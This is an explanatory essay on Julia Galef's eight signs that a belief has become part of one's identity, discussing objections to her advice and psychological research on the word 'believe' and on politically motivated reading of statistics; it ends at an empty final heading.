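# Julia Galef's signs that a belief has become part of your identity

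## What does it mean for a belief to become part of your identity?

Julia Galef is a writer and podcast host who covers how people reason and how they could reason better. In chapter 13 of her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021), she distinguishes between agreeing with a belief and identifying with it. When you identify with a belief, an argument against it feels like an argument against you. People who identify with a belief find it harder to notice when it is wrong, and they seldom realise that they identify with it, so Galef lists eight outward signs, including a righteous tone. The list comes late in a longer argument about why clever, well-informed people reason badly.

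### Why knowing about biases was not enough

Galef has hosted the podcast *Rationally Speaking* since 2010. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making, and she was its president until 2016, according to the biography in EA Forum's *Julia Galef*. She began with a simple plan to improve people's reasoning by teaching them about logical fallacies and cognitive biases (systematic errors that psychologists have catalogued), as she described in Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021).

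She now calls that naive. The people she saw online who knew the most about biases mostly applied that knowledge to other people. They had no wish to find out where they themselves were wrong, and Galef came to think that this held people back more than a lack of knowledge did. The idea came partly from *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, a series of essays by the blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, which she credited on Two Pages with MBS (2021) with first interesting her in the motivational side of reasoning. Scott Alexander, a blogger from the same circle, similarly recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that learning that biases existed didn't seem to help people much. The claim is still mostly Galef's judgment of her own teaching and deserves to be weighed as such.

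Scout mindset is Galef's name for the motivation to see things as they are, not as you wish they were. A scout asks whether a claim is true. Soldier mindset is the motivation to defend what you want to believe against evidence that threatens it. Galef took the military image from ordinary English, in which people shoot down objections and buttress their positions. Cognitive scientists call soldier mindset motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants to reach influences their reasoning, usually without their noticing. In a passage from her book quoted in The Motte's *Book Review*, Galef writes that people who want something to be true ask "Can I believe this?" and look for an excuse to accept it, while people who don't want it to be true ask "Must I believe this?" and look for an excuse to reject it.

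Galef's main example is the Dreyfus affair, which she retold on The Jordan Harbinger Show. In the late nineteenth century, French officers hunting for whoever had leaked secrets to the Germans settled on Alfred Dreyfus, the only Jewish member of the army's general staff. They searched his home, found nothing, and concluded that he had hidden the evidence well. One handwriting analyst thought Dreyfus had written the leaked memo and another thought he hadn't. The officers dismissed the second opinion because that analyst worked for the Bank of France, as did many Jews. When more memos turned up after Dreyfus had gone to prison, they supposed that he had taught another spy to copy his handwriting. The officers had a reason for each step, which is why motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning to the person doing it. Colonel Georges Picquart, who later took over the department, was also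 an antisemite, but he wanted to know who the spy was. He went through the old files and found the case against Dreyfus flimsy.

Nobody is a scout or a soldier all the time. On Clearer Thinking, Galef and her host compared finding the address of an appointment with arguing about politics. You want the right address because otherwise you'll be late, and you have no stake in which street it's on. Being right about politics brings you almost no direct benefit, but agreeing with your friends wins their approval. How you reason depends on how much you want the truth and how much you want one particular answer. Identity matters to Galef because it can make people want one particular answer very badly on almost any subject.

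### Agreeing and identifying

Politics and religion are the familiar examples. Liberals, conservatives, Baptists and atheists tend to be proud of what they are and to take disagreement personally. But Galef told The Jordan Harbinger Show that views on nutrition or on having children can provoke the same reaction, and that she saw it in arguments over programming languages when she lived in the San Francisco Bay Area.

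When a belief is part of your identity, you feel proud of holding it and attacked when someone challenges it. You can be confident in a belief without feeling either. If you're certain that a meeting starts at four and a colleague says five, you can check the calendar without feeling anything. Many people identify with beliefs that are correct, but they would have trouble finding out if one were wrong.

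Galef says that feeling embattled and feeling proud turn a belief into part of a person's identity. When other people mock or stigmatise a group for a belief, its members become more eager to defend the belief and feel solidarity with one another. People feel proud of a belief when holding it seems to show that they are virtuous or sensible.

Galef's example is the quarrel between parents who breast-feed and parents who use formula, which the press calls the "mommy wars". How much breast milk benefits a baby is an empirical and seemingly dry question, yet both sides feel under attack. In the passages that The Motte reproduces, formula-feeders say they constantly have to explain why they aren't breast-feeding, and feel that others think they are bad mothers. Breast-feeders complain of workplaces with nowhere comfortable to pump milk and of strangers who stare and whisper. Some argue that they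 are more oppressed than formula-feeders, because mothers don't get thrown out of restaurants for using a bottle.

A 2014 interview study offers a little outside support for Galef's claim that both sides can feel embattled at once. Christianity Today's *How Science Became Weapon in Mommy Wars* describes the study, which the writers Haelle and Willingham found in a sparse literature. Among the English, mostly white mothers interviewed, those who breast-fed felt pressure to hide their breasts in public, and those who used formula felt pressure to hide their bottles. Interviews with one fairly uniform group can't show how common the feeling is, or whether it changed anyone's reasoning.

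The two causes also reinforce each other. Rational Animations, a video channel that adapted these chapters, quotes Galef's explanation that to people who constantly hear they are wrong, declaring their superiority can feel like a legitimate response. So what sounds like smugness may have started as self-defence. That response can then provoke the other side, though this goes a little beyond what Galef says. A breast-feeding mother who has put up with stares takes comfort in the slogan "breast is best". A formula-feeding mother hears the slogan as an accusation and responds with some pride of her own. This makes the breast-feeding mother feel more embattled, so the quarrel can go on for years even if both behave reasonably.

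Rob Bensinger's *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"* (2021) lists three ways in which Galef says identity damages thinking. First, it directs your attention. If you feel that you must always be ready to defend a belief, you spend your time collecting evidence for it. A father who feels he must defend feeding his baby formula could read a dozen articles on infant nutrition and learn a great deal, nearly all of it in favour of formula.

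Identity also makes people reflexively reject any argument that feels like an attack on them or their group's standing. The father might dismiss a careful study of breast milk before reading its methods because its summary reminds him of a midwife who once made him feel small.

When a belief becomes part of your identity, changing your mind also becomes much harder. Dropping a mere opinion is briefly embarrassing, but for the father, dropping this one would mean admitting that the people who looked down on him had a point, and perhaps losing the company of the parents who took his side. Galef said on The Jordan Harbinger Show that if you pride yourself on a belief about the world, you have to go on believing it or feel bad about yourself.

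### From a small identity to a light one

The investor and essayist Paul Graham (2009) made a well-known earlier version of this argument in *Keep Your Identity Small*. He argued that discussions of politics and religion are so useless because these subjects become part of people's identity. A lack of definite answers doesn't explain it, since the cost of a government policy has a definite answer and people argue about that just as badly. On Graham's account, the problem comes from the people in the discussion rather than the topic. A discussion of a recent battle will probably turn political if it includes citizens of the countries involved, but a discussion of a Bronze Age battle won't, because no one knows which side to be on. For the same reason, heated arguments about programming languages don't show that all the languages are equally good.

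Graham concluded that if people can't think clearly about anything that has become part of their identity, they should let as little into it as possible, and preferably stop calling themselves anything. He wrote, "The more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you." He offers no evidence beyond his experience of online forums. Galef holds that identity makes clear thinking harder, but Graham goes further and claims that people can never argue fruitfully about something that is part of their identity. Her version is easier to believe, and it allows for remedies other than keeping one's identity small.

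After reading the essay, Galef at first resolved to avoid political labels and to stop calling herself a vegan or an atheist, but she gave this up as "not logistically feasible". Mike Smith notes in Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* (2023) that labels are useful because one word can replace a tedious explanation. Galef also doubts that people can rid themselves of all attachment to their views on something like politics. One could add that avoiding a label does little to reduce the attachment, since someone who never says "I'm a vegan" can still take offense at jokes about tofu.

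Galef recommends holding an identity lightly. In the book's phrase, the label is a description and not a flag, so you keep it only while it fits. She calls herself a feminist, for example, because the word describes what she currently believes, and she would stop if she came to think feminism wrong or harmful. Smith points out that this lets you call yourself an X and disagree with certain other Xs, without feeling a duty to defend them just because they are on your team.

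People can keep a belief from becoming part of their identity and still fight for a cause. Galef argues that activists often face a trade-off between asserting their identity and having an effect. Venting to people who already agree reinforces the activists' identity a little and changes almost nothing, while an effective protest can do a good deal to reinforce identity and bring about change. The Humane League, an animal rights group whose story Astral Codex Ten retells from Galef's book, used to picket laboratories that tested on animals. It evaluated the pickets, found that they rarely worked, and began pressing agricultural companies for better conditions instead, which spared far more animals. Its members cared about animals as much as before, but they had been willing to ask whether the pickets that made them feel like activists were helping.

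Galef's main exercise for loosening an identity is the ideological Turing test. Alan Turing proposed that a machine counts as intelligent if people who talk with it can't tell it from a human. The economist Bryan Caplan (2011) adapted the idea to politics. He argued that you understand an opposing view if you can state it so well that its believers would take you for one of them. He was answering Paul Krugman, a fellow economist, who had said that liberals can imitate conservatives but conservatives can't imitate liberals. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, published on Bet On It, Caplan sketched a trial in which libertarian readers question the contestants for an hour and then vote on who isn't really a libertarian. He offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, he admitted that the test is imperfect, especially for very idiosyncratic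 views.

Caplan's test began as a challenge to the other side, and Galef turned it into one to try on yourself. She values it as an emotional exercise as much as a check on knowledge, because stating the other side's case without sneering can be so unpleasant that people refuse to try. It feels like helping the enemy. Since few people can arrange an audience of opponents, she suggests at least asking whether someone on the other side would happily sign their name to your description of their view. This is a far weaker test than Caplan's, because people grade themselves, and someone in soldier mindset will grade generously.

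Galef's last piece of advice is to take pride in being a scout. She thinks people need something to be proud of, so she wants them to congratulate themselves for noticing an error or understanding an opponent, neither of which ties them to a particular belief. In a note to his essay, Graham allowed that "scientist" might be worth keeping as a label, since it commits you only to following the evidence. He compared it to a sign in a cupboard saying that the cupboard must be kept empty. Galef also thinks that changing the people around you is one of the biggest things you can do to change your thinking, a view Kling quotes in *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*.

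### Objections to the advice

Some readers don't want a lighter identity. Galef advises against treating an identity as a central source of pride and meaning. *Hold your identity up to the light*, an essay by HxLibraries in the newsletter *Heterodoxy in the Stacks*, describes the writer's urge to slam the book shut at this advice. For the writer, identity is such a source, and it brings peace of mind, a sense of purpose and somewhere to belong. The essay accepts that identity shapes what people believe, but recommends understanding it better instead of loosening it. One method is to take a statement about yourself and ask "why?" five times in a row. The writer began with a distrust of experts and traced it to a view about who holds power.

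Galef came closest to an answer on The Jordan Harbinger Show, where she called pride "almost an emotional necessity" and suggested keeping it but attaching it to habits of thought. Much of what the essay has in mind needs no answer, because Galef's warning is about beliefs, and family, region and ethnicity make no claim that evidence could overturn. Religion and political conviction are the hard cases, because the meaning they provide depends partly on the belief's being true. A believer who treats a faith as provisional has already given up some of what it offered, and satisfaction at having reasoned well seems a poor substitute for a congregation. Kling adds that the group could lose too, since it may survive by rewarding loyalty even where each member would think better without it. Galef can fairly say that seeing clearly is worth these losses, but she tends to play them down.

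Dylan Matthews raised the other objection when he interviewed Galef for Vox's *The book that changed how I think about thinking* (2021). If identities distort thinking, adopting a new one seems unwise, and people who call themselves scouts might go easy on each other and grow smug towards outside critics. Galef replied that an identity's effect depends on what you take pride in. Pride in admitting mistakes rewards you for noticing them, while pride in always being right would discourage you from doing so.

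Matthews wasn't fully persuaded, and gave an example from his own life. He and Galef both belong to effective altruism, a movement that prides itself on using evidence to do good, which is a very scout-like source of pride. Yet when critical coverage of Scott Alexander appeared, Matthews's instinct was that Scott was "one of us" and needed protecting. Galef's reply doesn't address this case, because it deals with pride and Matthews was describing embattlement. He felt loyal to people under attack, and taking pride in well-chosen virtues doesn't remove that feeling.

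When Galef catches herself reaching for rebuttals to a criticism of her own group, she stops and imagines that the criticism is sound. She considers how bad that would be and what she would say in public, and usually finds that it would be bearable before she asks whether the criticism is true. Matthews calmed himself down differently. He would concede that the critics had a point about structural change, remind himself that structural change is hard, and fit the complaint into what he already thought. Someone in soldier mindset could do that just as comfortably. Galef's exercise is better because she accepts the possible loss before she weighs the argument, but it only helps people who notice they are getting defensive.

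## What are the eight signs, and what does each one show?

Galef offers the eight signs (pages 193 to 197) as a way to notice that a belief has become part of your identity. The list begins with how people present themselves, moves on to who belongs to their group and how they feel about rival groups, and ends with a sense of duty to defend the belief. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it is only a reason to look closer.

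### How people present themselves

The first sign is using the phrase "I believe". Tom Chivers, who discusses the signs in UnHerd, compares "I believe that women are changing the world!" with "Women are changing the world." The first version is partly about the speaker, so anyone who disputes it seems to be disputing her as well. Derek Sivers writes in *The more emotional the belief, the less likely it's true* that people may use "believe" to mean "my identity depends on this". He is describing people who answer a challenge by insisting on how deeply they believe, as if strength of feeling were evidence.

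The phrase may also help create the attachment. Clearer Thinking (2017) warns that once people have told others they "believe" an idea, they become protective of it and less likely to back down if the evidence turns against it. But the article also distinguishes seven meanings of the word, and many uses are harmless, such as saying "I believe the pharmacy closes at six" to warn your listener to check.

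The reviewer at The Motte found this part of the book "iffy" for that reason. In chapter 9, Galef praises Benjamin Franklin, who noticed when he was young that people rejected his arguments more often when he used words like "certainly" and "undoubtedly". He trained himself to say "I think", "If I'm not mistaken" or "It appears to me at present" instead. The reviewer likes this way of talking and defends "I believe that" as a way to mark a statement as opinion. So Galef seems to recommend a habit in one chapter and treat it as a warning sign in another. The reviewer doubts that she means every "I believe", but thinks the passage reads like a contradiction.

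The objection is fair, since the phrase "I believe" tells you very little by itself. But Franklin was hedging, and you can usually tell a hedge from a creed by replacing "I believe" with "I think". "I think the pharmacy closes at six" means the same as "I believe the pharmacy closes at six". "I believe in public libraries" can't be reworded this way without changing its meaning. The closest version is something like "I think public libraries are worth what they cost", but the speaker probably wasn't talking about money. You can also try removing the phrase. The pharmacy sentence then becomes more confident, while Chivers's sentence about women loses only its reference to the speaker.

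Replacing "believe" with "think" doesn't settle every case. "I believe nuclear power is safe" can easily become "I think nuclear power is safe," but you'd need to hear the speaker's tone to know whether they were hedging or taking a stand. "I believe in God" fails the test even when the speaker is simply answering a question.

The second sign is getting annoyed when someone criticizes an ideology. Speaking to the physicist Sean Carroll on Mindscape's *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, Galef compared the feeling to someone stomping on your country's flag. A vegetarian, for example, might see a headline about iron deficiency in meat-free diets and get annoyed before opening the article, even though it doesn't mention her and she might find it useful.

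Criticism can also be annoying because it's bad. A nurse who has spent the week with measles patients may lose her temper at an article claiming that the vaccine is useless, whether or not she takes pride in her views. Comparing your reactions to good and bad criticism can help you work out why you're annoyed. You're probably reacting to the quality of the argument if a feeble article irritates you and a careful one interests you, but to the threat if the careful one irritates you more. Galef suggested to Carroll a similar check for fringe theories. Nobody has time to look into all of them, but if you get angry when someone else takes one seriously, lack of time probably wasn't your real reason for ignoring it.

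The third sign is defiant language. HxLibraries gives Galef's example as "Proud Nerd" merchandise. A mug with that slogan makes sense only if somebody thinks nerds should be ashamed. Its owner is answering critics who may not be present, which combines the embattlement and the pride that Galef thinks turn beliefs into identities. Being a nerd isn't really a belief, though, so it can't be right or wrong. The sign matters more on a T-shirt that reads "Unapologetic carnivore", because the wearer has dismissed in advance some arguments about meat that might be good.

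But someone may wear the T-shirt as a joke or because it was a gift. People whom others despise also have good reason to say they aren't ashamed. A gay couple at a Pride march, for example, are asserting their standing as people, which no study could refute.

A righteous tone is easiest to hear in the phrase "Period. Full stop.", which HxLibraries also reports from the book. Boris Smus, in *The Scout Mindset by Julia Galef*, parodies the habit with a sentence that has a full stop after every word. Someone who says "Rent control works. Period." adds no evidence with the word "Period". The speaker is only warning listeners that he will think less of anyone who asks a further question, so a dispute about rents can become a dispute about who is a decent person.

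The same word is harmless in "You're not going to the party, period", because a parent who says this is giving an order rather than making a claim. It's also reasonable to say that slavery was wrong, full stop. The tone is more revealing when evidence could change the answer, as it could with rent control.

### Who belongs to the group

Gatekeeping means deciding who may use a label. According to HxLibraries, Galef's version is "You're not ___" followed by "if" or "unless". One could say, for example, "You're not a feminist if you take your husband's name." The speaker treats a view about surnames as a condition of membership. This puts pressure on existing members, who know they could lose their place if they have doubts about that view. Galef told Mindscape that people who identify strongly with a cause often feel tempted to attack groups that differ from them on perhaps a tenth of the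 issues, which feels good and leads to a lot of infighting.

Some sentences of this form are just definitions. "You're not a vegetarian if you eat chicken" is useful to anyone cooking dinner. The Motte's reviewer defends this kind of gatekeeping with the example of "TERF", short for "trans-exclusionary radical feminist" and usually an insult. The reviewer objects to calling anyone vaguely transphobic a TERF, because words have meanings and a careless accusation can do harm. Someone who says "You're not a TERF unless you're a radical feminist" is following Galef's formula but isn't necessarily protecting a group they belong to.

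You can often tell whether the speaker cares about the definition or is guarding the group by imagining that the chicken-eater agrees to call themselves something else. That would satisfy a speaker who cared about the definition, but one who was guarding the group would probably start criticizing the person for eating chicken.

### Hostility to the other side

The schadenfreude Galef has in mind is pleasure at the humiliation of a rival ideological group. It suggests that you see the issue as "a fight between people, not ideas", a phrase Chivers quotes from her. He also quotes her description of a woman who holds her political identity lightly. When her party wins an election, she is happy because she expects it to run the country better, and she isn't tempted to taunt the losers.

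Chivers's own example is a tweet by Yanis Varoufakis, the Greek economist and politician, from 15 August 2021, the day the Taliban entered Kabul. Varoufakis hailed the final defeat of "liberal-neocon imperialism", offered the women of Afghanistan his movement's solidarity, and told them to hang in there. Chivers concludes that he was more interested in the fight with his own opponents than in the women, who were about to live under a theocracy. That's a plausible reading of a dreadful tweet, but it's a guess about a stranger's feelings. Varoufakis may sincerely have thought the end of a foreign occupation was good news and written clumsily about everything else.

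Pleasure at someone's defeat can have decent causes too. People cheer when a court convicts a swindler, and a woman who has campaigned against a toxic dump for ten years may well celebrate when the company that runs it goes bankrupt. But she could ask herself which outcome she would have liked best. If she cares about the dump, she would have preferred the directors to agree with her years ago and clean it up. If that thought disappoints her a little, because the directors would have escaped their humiliation, she has started to care about the fight for its own sake.

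Epithets, the seventh sign, are insulting names for the other side. Chivers mentions "social justice warriors", "the wokerati" and "neckbeards". Once you've sorted an opponent into a type, you can dismiss anything they say as what that type always says. But people also pick up these words from their friends without much thought, and some are just the shortest name available. "Antivaxxer" is rude, for example, but it's much shorter than "person who campaigns against vaccination". One test is whether you'd use the word to someone's face while trying to persuade them.

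### A duty to defend the view

The last sign is feeling that you have to defend your view. On Mindscape, Galef described a man she interviewed for the book who used to identify strongly as a feminist. When he saw someone being wrong about feminism online, he often felt compelled to argue. Later he deliberately tried to hold the label more lightly. He would probably still call himself a feminist, but he now hears criticism of feminism as criticism of some ideas, which he may or may not agree with, rather than as an attack on his tribe. He wants to know if the critics are right, and he no longer has to argue with them when he thinks they're wrong.

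Annoyance at criticism is as relevant here as it is to the other signs near the top of the list, because it often draws people into the argument.

Some people have to defend a view. A press officer does it for a living, and a scientist owes readers a reply when someone finds a possible error in her paper. Others step in because a false claim could hurt someone. As Galef tells it, the man in her story had no such reason. If you feel the same urge to defend a view, you can ask yourself whether you'd be content if someone else replied, or if nobody did.

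Feeling obliged to answer can also make people argue worse. Galef described two ways of dismissing an implausible claim. One person admits they can't immediately find the flaw in the argument but thinks the conclusion is too unlikely to be worth their time. Another feels they must have a rebuttal, so they give a weak one. Galef considers the first much more honest, though a debate judge would probably favor the second.

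### The same belief with and without the signs

Cat owners disagree about whether pet cats should stay indoors. One owner might put the case for it like this:

> I believe every cat deserves to be safe indoors, full stop. If you let yours roam, you're not a cat lover, and when the free-range crowd come crying about their vet bills, I won't pretend to be sorry.

Another might say:

> We keep ours in. The road's busy, and she was killing a lot of birds. If we lived on a farm I'd probably let her out.

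Both owners keep their cats indoors, and they may be equally sure that they're right. The first owner's three sentences include a creed, a righteous tone, some gatekeeping, a mild epithet and a little schadenfreude, and the only reason she gives is safety. If a good study found that indoor cats suffer badly from boredom, the second owner would weigh that against the road and the birds, but the first would have to wonder whether she had been a cat lover all this time, and whether the people she'd laughed at were.

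Her opponents could show the same signs, such as a "Proud Free-Range Cat Mum" bumper sticker, so the signs don't help decide what is best for cats. One outburst also doesn't prove that the first owner's belief is part of her identity. She may be upset because a car killed her last cat a week ago.

### Why the list is for checking yourself

Chivers remarks that the signs are easy to see in other people, as he found with Varoufakis, and much harder to detect in yourself. Mike Smith's review for Internet Infidels makes the same observation about soldier mindset in general. When Chivers looks for the signs in himself, he first says that he rarely uses epithets, then comes up with "Corbynistas" (supporters of Jeremy Corbyn, the former Labour leader), "antivaxxers" and "wambs", his word for people who aren't nerds. He supposes that he identifies as a sort of centrist, science-minded nerd. He is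 sure that he has other beliefs that have more to do with his self-image than with understanding the world, but he doesn't name one.

One commenter under the article accused Chivers of smirking at other people's name-calling and then doing it himself. This is unfair, since Chivers was admitting to it, but it shows how quickly readers can use such a list against others. People online had already done this with lists of cognitive biases. On Mindscape, Galef compared knowing about biases to having a tool that you can use to find out what's true or to build an airtight defence of whatever you want to believe.

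The eight signs are even easier to misuse than accusations of fallacy, because you have to follow someone's argument to accuse them of a fallacy, but anyone can spot the word "period". If you tell a person that they're only gatekeeping, you can avoid considering whether they're right about what the label means. You also give them another reason to feel embattled.

You also know when you feel annoyance, schadenfreude or a sense of duty, which other people can only infer from what you say. Only the campaigner knows whether she would have been disappointed to see the directors change their minds. An outsider usually has to guess whether a case is innocent or revealing.

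People aren't very honest about themselves. In a passage quoted in Bensinger's *Outline*, Galef writes that a key obstacle to scout mindset is "our conviction that we're already in it". She suggests that the best evidence of being a scout may be that you can point to times when you were a soldier. By that standard, if you find none of the eight signs in yourself, you probably haven't looked hard enough. Old messages and posts are better evidence than your present feelings, because you wrote them before you knew what you'd be checking for.

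A programmer who reviewed the book on the blog The Leo Zone gives an example of this. He had thought his jokes and personal remarks about Donald Trump contributed to the conversation, but he decided that they mostly helped him seem clever and fit in, and that they could hide how little he knew about a topic. He also unsubscribed from several online forums after realising they were mostly one group insulting another, and began trying to read articles whose headlines put him off.

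When you hear the signs in someone else, Galef's approach to disagreement is more useful than pointing them out. She told Clearer Thinking that people who are upset or passionate often overstate their case, so she tries to find the sense in which they're right instead of attacking the exaggeration. She also volunteers a weakness in her own position or a point in favour of theirs, because someone who only wanted to win wouldn't do that. This doesn't always work, but she finds that it can often bring someone who began in soldier mindset at least part of the way out of it.

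## How well do the signs pick out biased thinking?

Galef's list depends on the claims that the signs reveal which beliefs a person identifies with and that people reason worse about those beliefs. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a man who wears his football team's scarf to work plainly identifies with the team, but he may still be good at judging whether it will win on Saturday.

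A researcher could test both claims at once by counting the signs in what people say about gun control, showing them a study that contradicts their view, and checking whether the people with the most signs show the most bias in evaluating it. Research on the word "believe" covers part of the first claim, and research on how partisans read statistics covers much of the second.

### When people say "believe"

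People choose the word "believe" less casually than you might expect, so "I believe" may be a better sign than it seems, even though people use it about pharmacies as well as about God. In *Does "Think" Mean the Same Thing as "Believe"?*, Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen gave 75 American adults sentences with a missing verb, such as "Zane _____ that Jesus turned water into wine". The participants chose "believe" over "think" for 89% of the religious sentences and 18% of the factual ones. When another 80 people could write in any verb, the figures fell to 51% and 8%, because many preferred a different word, such as "knows".

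Those sentences differed in subject as well as in the kind of belief. To avoid this, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann, in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, used pairs of stories that end with the same opinion. In one pair, Kerry and Terry both refuse aspirin for their headaches. Kerry's medical school teaches that water cures headaches and aspirin doesn't, while Terry's church teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. People were more likely to say that Terry "believes" aspirin is not a cure than that Kerry does. The same pattern appeared with the nearest local words in Thailand, China and Vanuatu, but not in rural Ghana.

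Participants used "believe" no more for obscure facts, such as what bronze contains, than for familiar ones, such as where Brazil is, so they weren't just using it to mean "isn't sure". That counts a little against the reviewer at The Motte who defended "I believe" as a way to mark an opinion. But the participants were describing other people's beliefs, and someone who says "I believe" about their own may well be hedging.

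Galef's sign is also meant to work for nonreligious beliefs. Neil Van Leeuwen, the philosopher who worked on both studies, thinks the difference extends to politics. In *Religion as Make-Believe* (2026), he argues that polarization occurs partly because claims that people ought to treat as ordinary facts, such as human-caused climate change, become markers of identity. People then hold them much as they hold articles of faith.

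Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, tested the idea outside religion. In one of their stories, Adam doesn't accept a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a humanitarian organization. Some participants read that Adam cares about the truth and would change his mind given strong evidence. Others read that he wants to be a loyal friend and would feel he was wronging John. Across this story and three others, people chose "believes" more often for the character with a motive like loyalty. But "believes" was the more popular word overall, so many people also used it for characters who cared about the evidence. Treating the word as a sign of an identity-held belief would therefore have produced many false positives.

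In a second experiment, two characters give a survey company the same opinion, for example that artificial intelligence will never achieve human-like consciousness. Alex says "I believe" it and Blaine says "I think" it. Participants guessed who would be more likely to change their mind if the evidence went the other way, and their answers averaged about 1.5 on a scale from -3 (definitely Alex) to 3 (definitely Blaine). They also leaned toward Blaine when Alex stated the opinion flatly and Blaine gave it a 98% chance, so leaving out "I believe" isn't enough to make a speaker sound open-minded.

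Many listeners share Galef's suspicion of the phrase. That suspicion may come from experience with stubborn people, or it may be a stereotype. Alex and Blaine are fictional, so nobody could check whether Alex would have been harder to persuade.

Some philosophers also doubt that there are two kinds of belief for the words to track. *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, a 2024 reply, argues that what people believe often explains their odd behaviour better than any special way of believing it. For instance, people who believe in a god who works in mysterious ways have little to check, even if they are very open-minded. Galef can accept this for many religious beliefs. The question matters more to her when people could check a claim but don't.

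### Do people read evidence worse when their identity is at stake?

In chapter 4 of her book, Galef cites a survey by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, on whether humans are causing global warming. According to her account, as quoted by The Motte, among people with the least scientific knowledge, about 33% of both liberals and conservatives believed that humans were. Among people with the most, nearly 100% of liberals believed it, but only 20% of conservatives did. Galef argues that better-informed people ought to converge on the truth, but in this survey they disagreed more than the least informed did.

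The survey can't show whether knowledgeable conservatives used what they knew to fend off unwelcome evidence, or had read different things and trusted different experts. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tried to find out by giving everyone the same evidence. They suspected that people agree with their group to protect their standing in it, but only on the few factual questions that have come to signal membership. Most questions, such as whether antibiotics work, don't divide Americans in this way.

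The researchers first measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their skill with numbers and their readiness to use it. Each person then saw the results of one made-up study. For some it was a trial of a skin cream, and for others a comparison of cities that had and hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The figures stayed the same, but the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the right answer changed. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, a later paper on the same problem, illustrates it with these numbers:

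| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime went up in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and in 84% of the cities without one (107 of 128), so the cities with a ban did better. The researchers had picked numbers that would mislead anyone who took a shortcut. The ban looks like a failure to someone who notices only that crime went up in 223 of the cities with a ban and down in 75. It also looks like a failure to someone who compares 223 with 107 and overlooks that the table includes more than twice as many cities with a ban. Fifty-nine percent of the participants got the answer wrong.

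Numeracy helped a great deal with the skin cream problem, which 75% of the most numerate tenth of participants answered correctly. Only 57% of that group answered the gun ban problem correctly. Kahan (2017), the published version of the study, estimates that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the figures correctly when the figures favoured their political side than when they didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

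Kahan's explanation resembles Galef's two questions, "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?" Suppose a numerate Democrat who favours gun control sees the table above. She dislikes the answer she gets from the shortcut, so she works out the percentages and finds the mistake. An equally numerate Republican likes that answer and stops there. If the researchers swap the headings, she stops early and he does the arithmetic. Less numerate people may dislike an answer just as much, but they are less able to find what's wrong with it.

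This result became famous partly because it suggested that clever people are the most biased. Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce that part. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced it, six papers that failed to, and three with mixed results. Those with mixed results include Persson and colleagues (2021), who registered their plans before running the experiment.

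Kahan and a co-author had argued that such failures might come from small samples that didn't represent the American public. So Stagnaro and his colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, and one of the original researchers confirmed that this sample would answer the complaint. They kept the original numbers and tested four topics besides gun control: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

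People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. The gap was about the same whether or not they were good with numbers. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the reverse of what Kahan had found, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

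Galef uses Kahan's survey to warn that being smart and knowledgeable doesn't make you a scout. In the larger study, numerate people got more answers right but favoured their own side about as much as everyone else did. These data give little reason to think that intelligence makes partisanship worse, but Galef's warning, unlike Kahan's argument, doesn't depend on that claim.

### The objection from prior beliefs

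A partisan gap doesn't have to come from identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised this objection to Kahan's experiment, as Stagnaro and colleagues explain. The most numerate participants may have relied more heavily on what they already believed about guns, rather than defending their side.

Relying on what you already believe is often sensible. If your kitchen scale shows that the cat weighs 40 kilos, you suspect the scale. Someone who has read ten studies in which gun bans reduced crime has a similar reason to scrutinize an eleventh that finds the opposite. Democrats and Republicans have usually heard different evidence, so a gap between them doesn't by itself show whether party or evidence is responsible.

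Kahan's data provide weak evidence that expectations matter. A participant of average politics and numeracy was about 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it linked the ban to more crime. Kahan hadn't predicted this, and suggests that many people on both sides expected the ban not to work.

Stagnaro and his colleagues therefore adjusted for participants' prior beliefs. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched what they already believed, but the effect of their politics fell only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is fairly good evidence that identity has an effect of its own, though not conclusive, because a short survey can't capture everything a person has heard about taxes or the police. But the adjustment could also hide part of identity's effect, since people may have formed some of those prior beliefs out of loyalty.

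The effect is stronger in some studies than in others. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,500 Americans figures about lockdowns, vaccines, masks and other measures. They found no sign that politics affected how participants read the numbers, which is surprising given how bitterly Americans disagreed about the subject. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* did find that people judging climate evidence leaned towards their existing attitudes, again with no clear difference between more and less numerate people.

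Difficulty seems to be part of the explanation. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that people's first answers leaned towards their ideology, but the bias dropped significantly when they saw a simpler version of the problem. This fits Kahan's account, since people given an easy problem don't come across a wrong answer that suits them and stop there. If this is right, identity should do the most harm in disputes where the evidence is hard to interpret.

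None of these experiments measured identity quite as Galef means it. Kahan and Stagnaro used people's party and ideology, but a loyal Democrat may neither take pride in her opinion about handguns nor feel attacked when someone disputes it. The gap might be much wider than nine points among people who do feel this way about their opinions. Galef would expect so, but an average over all partisans doesn't test this.

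### How much a sign should change your mind

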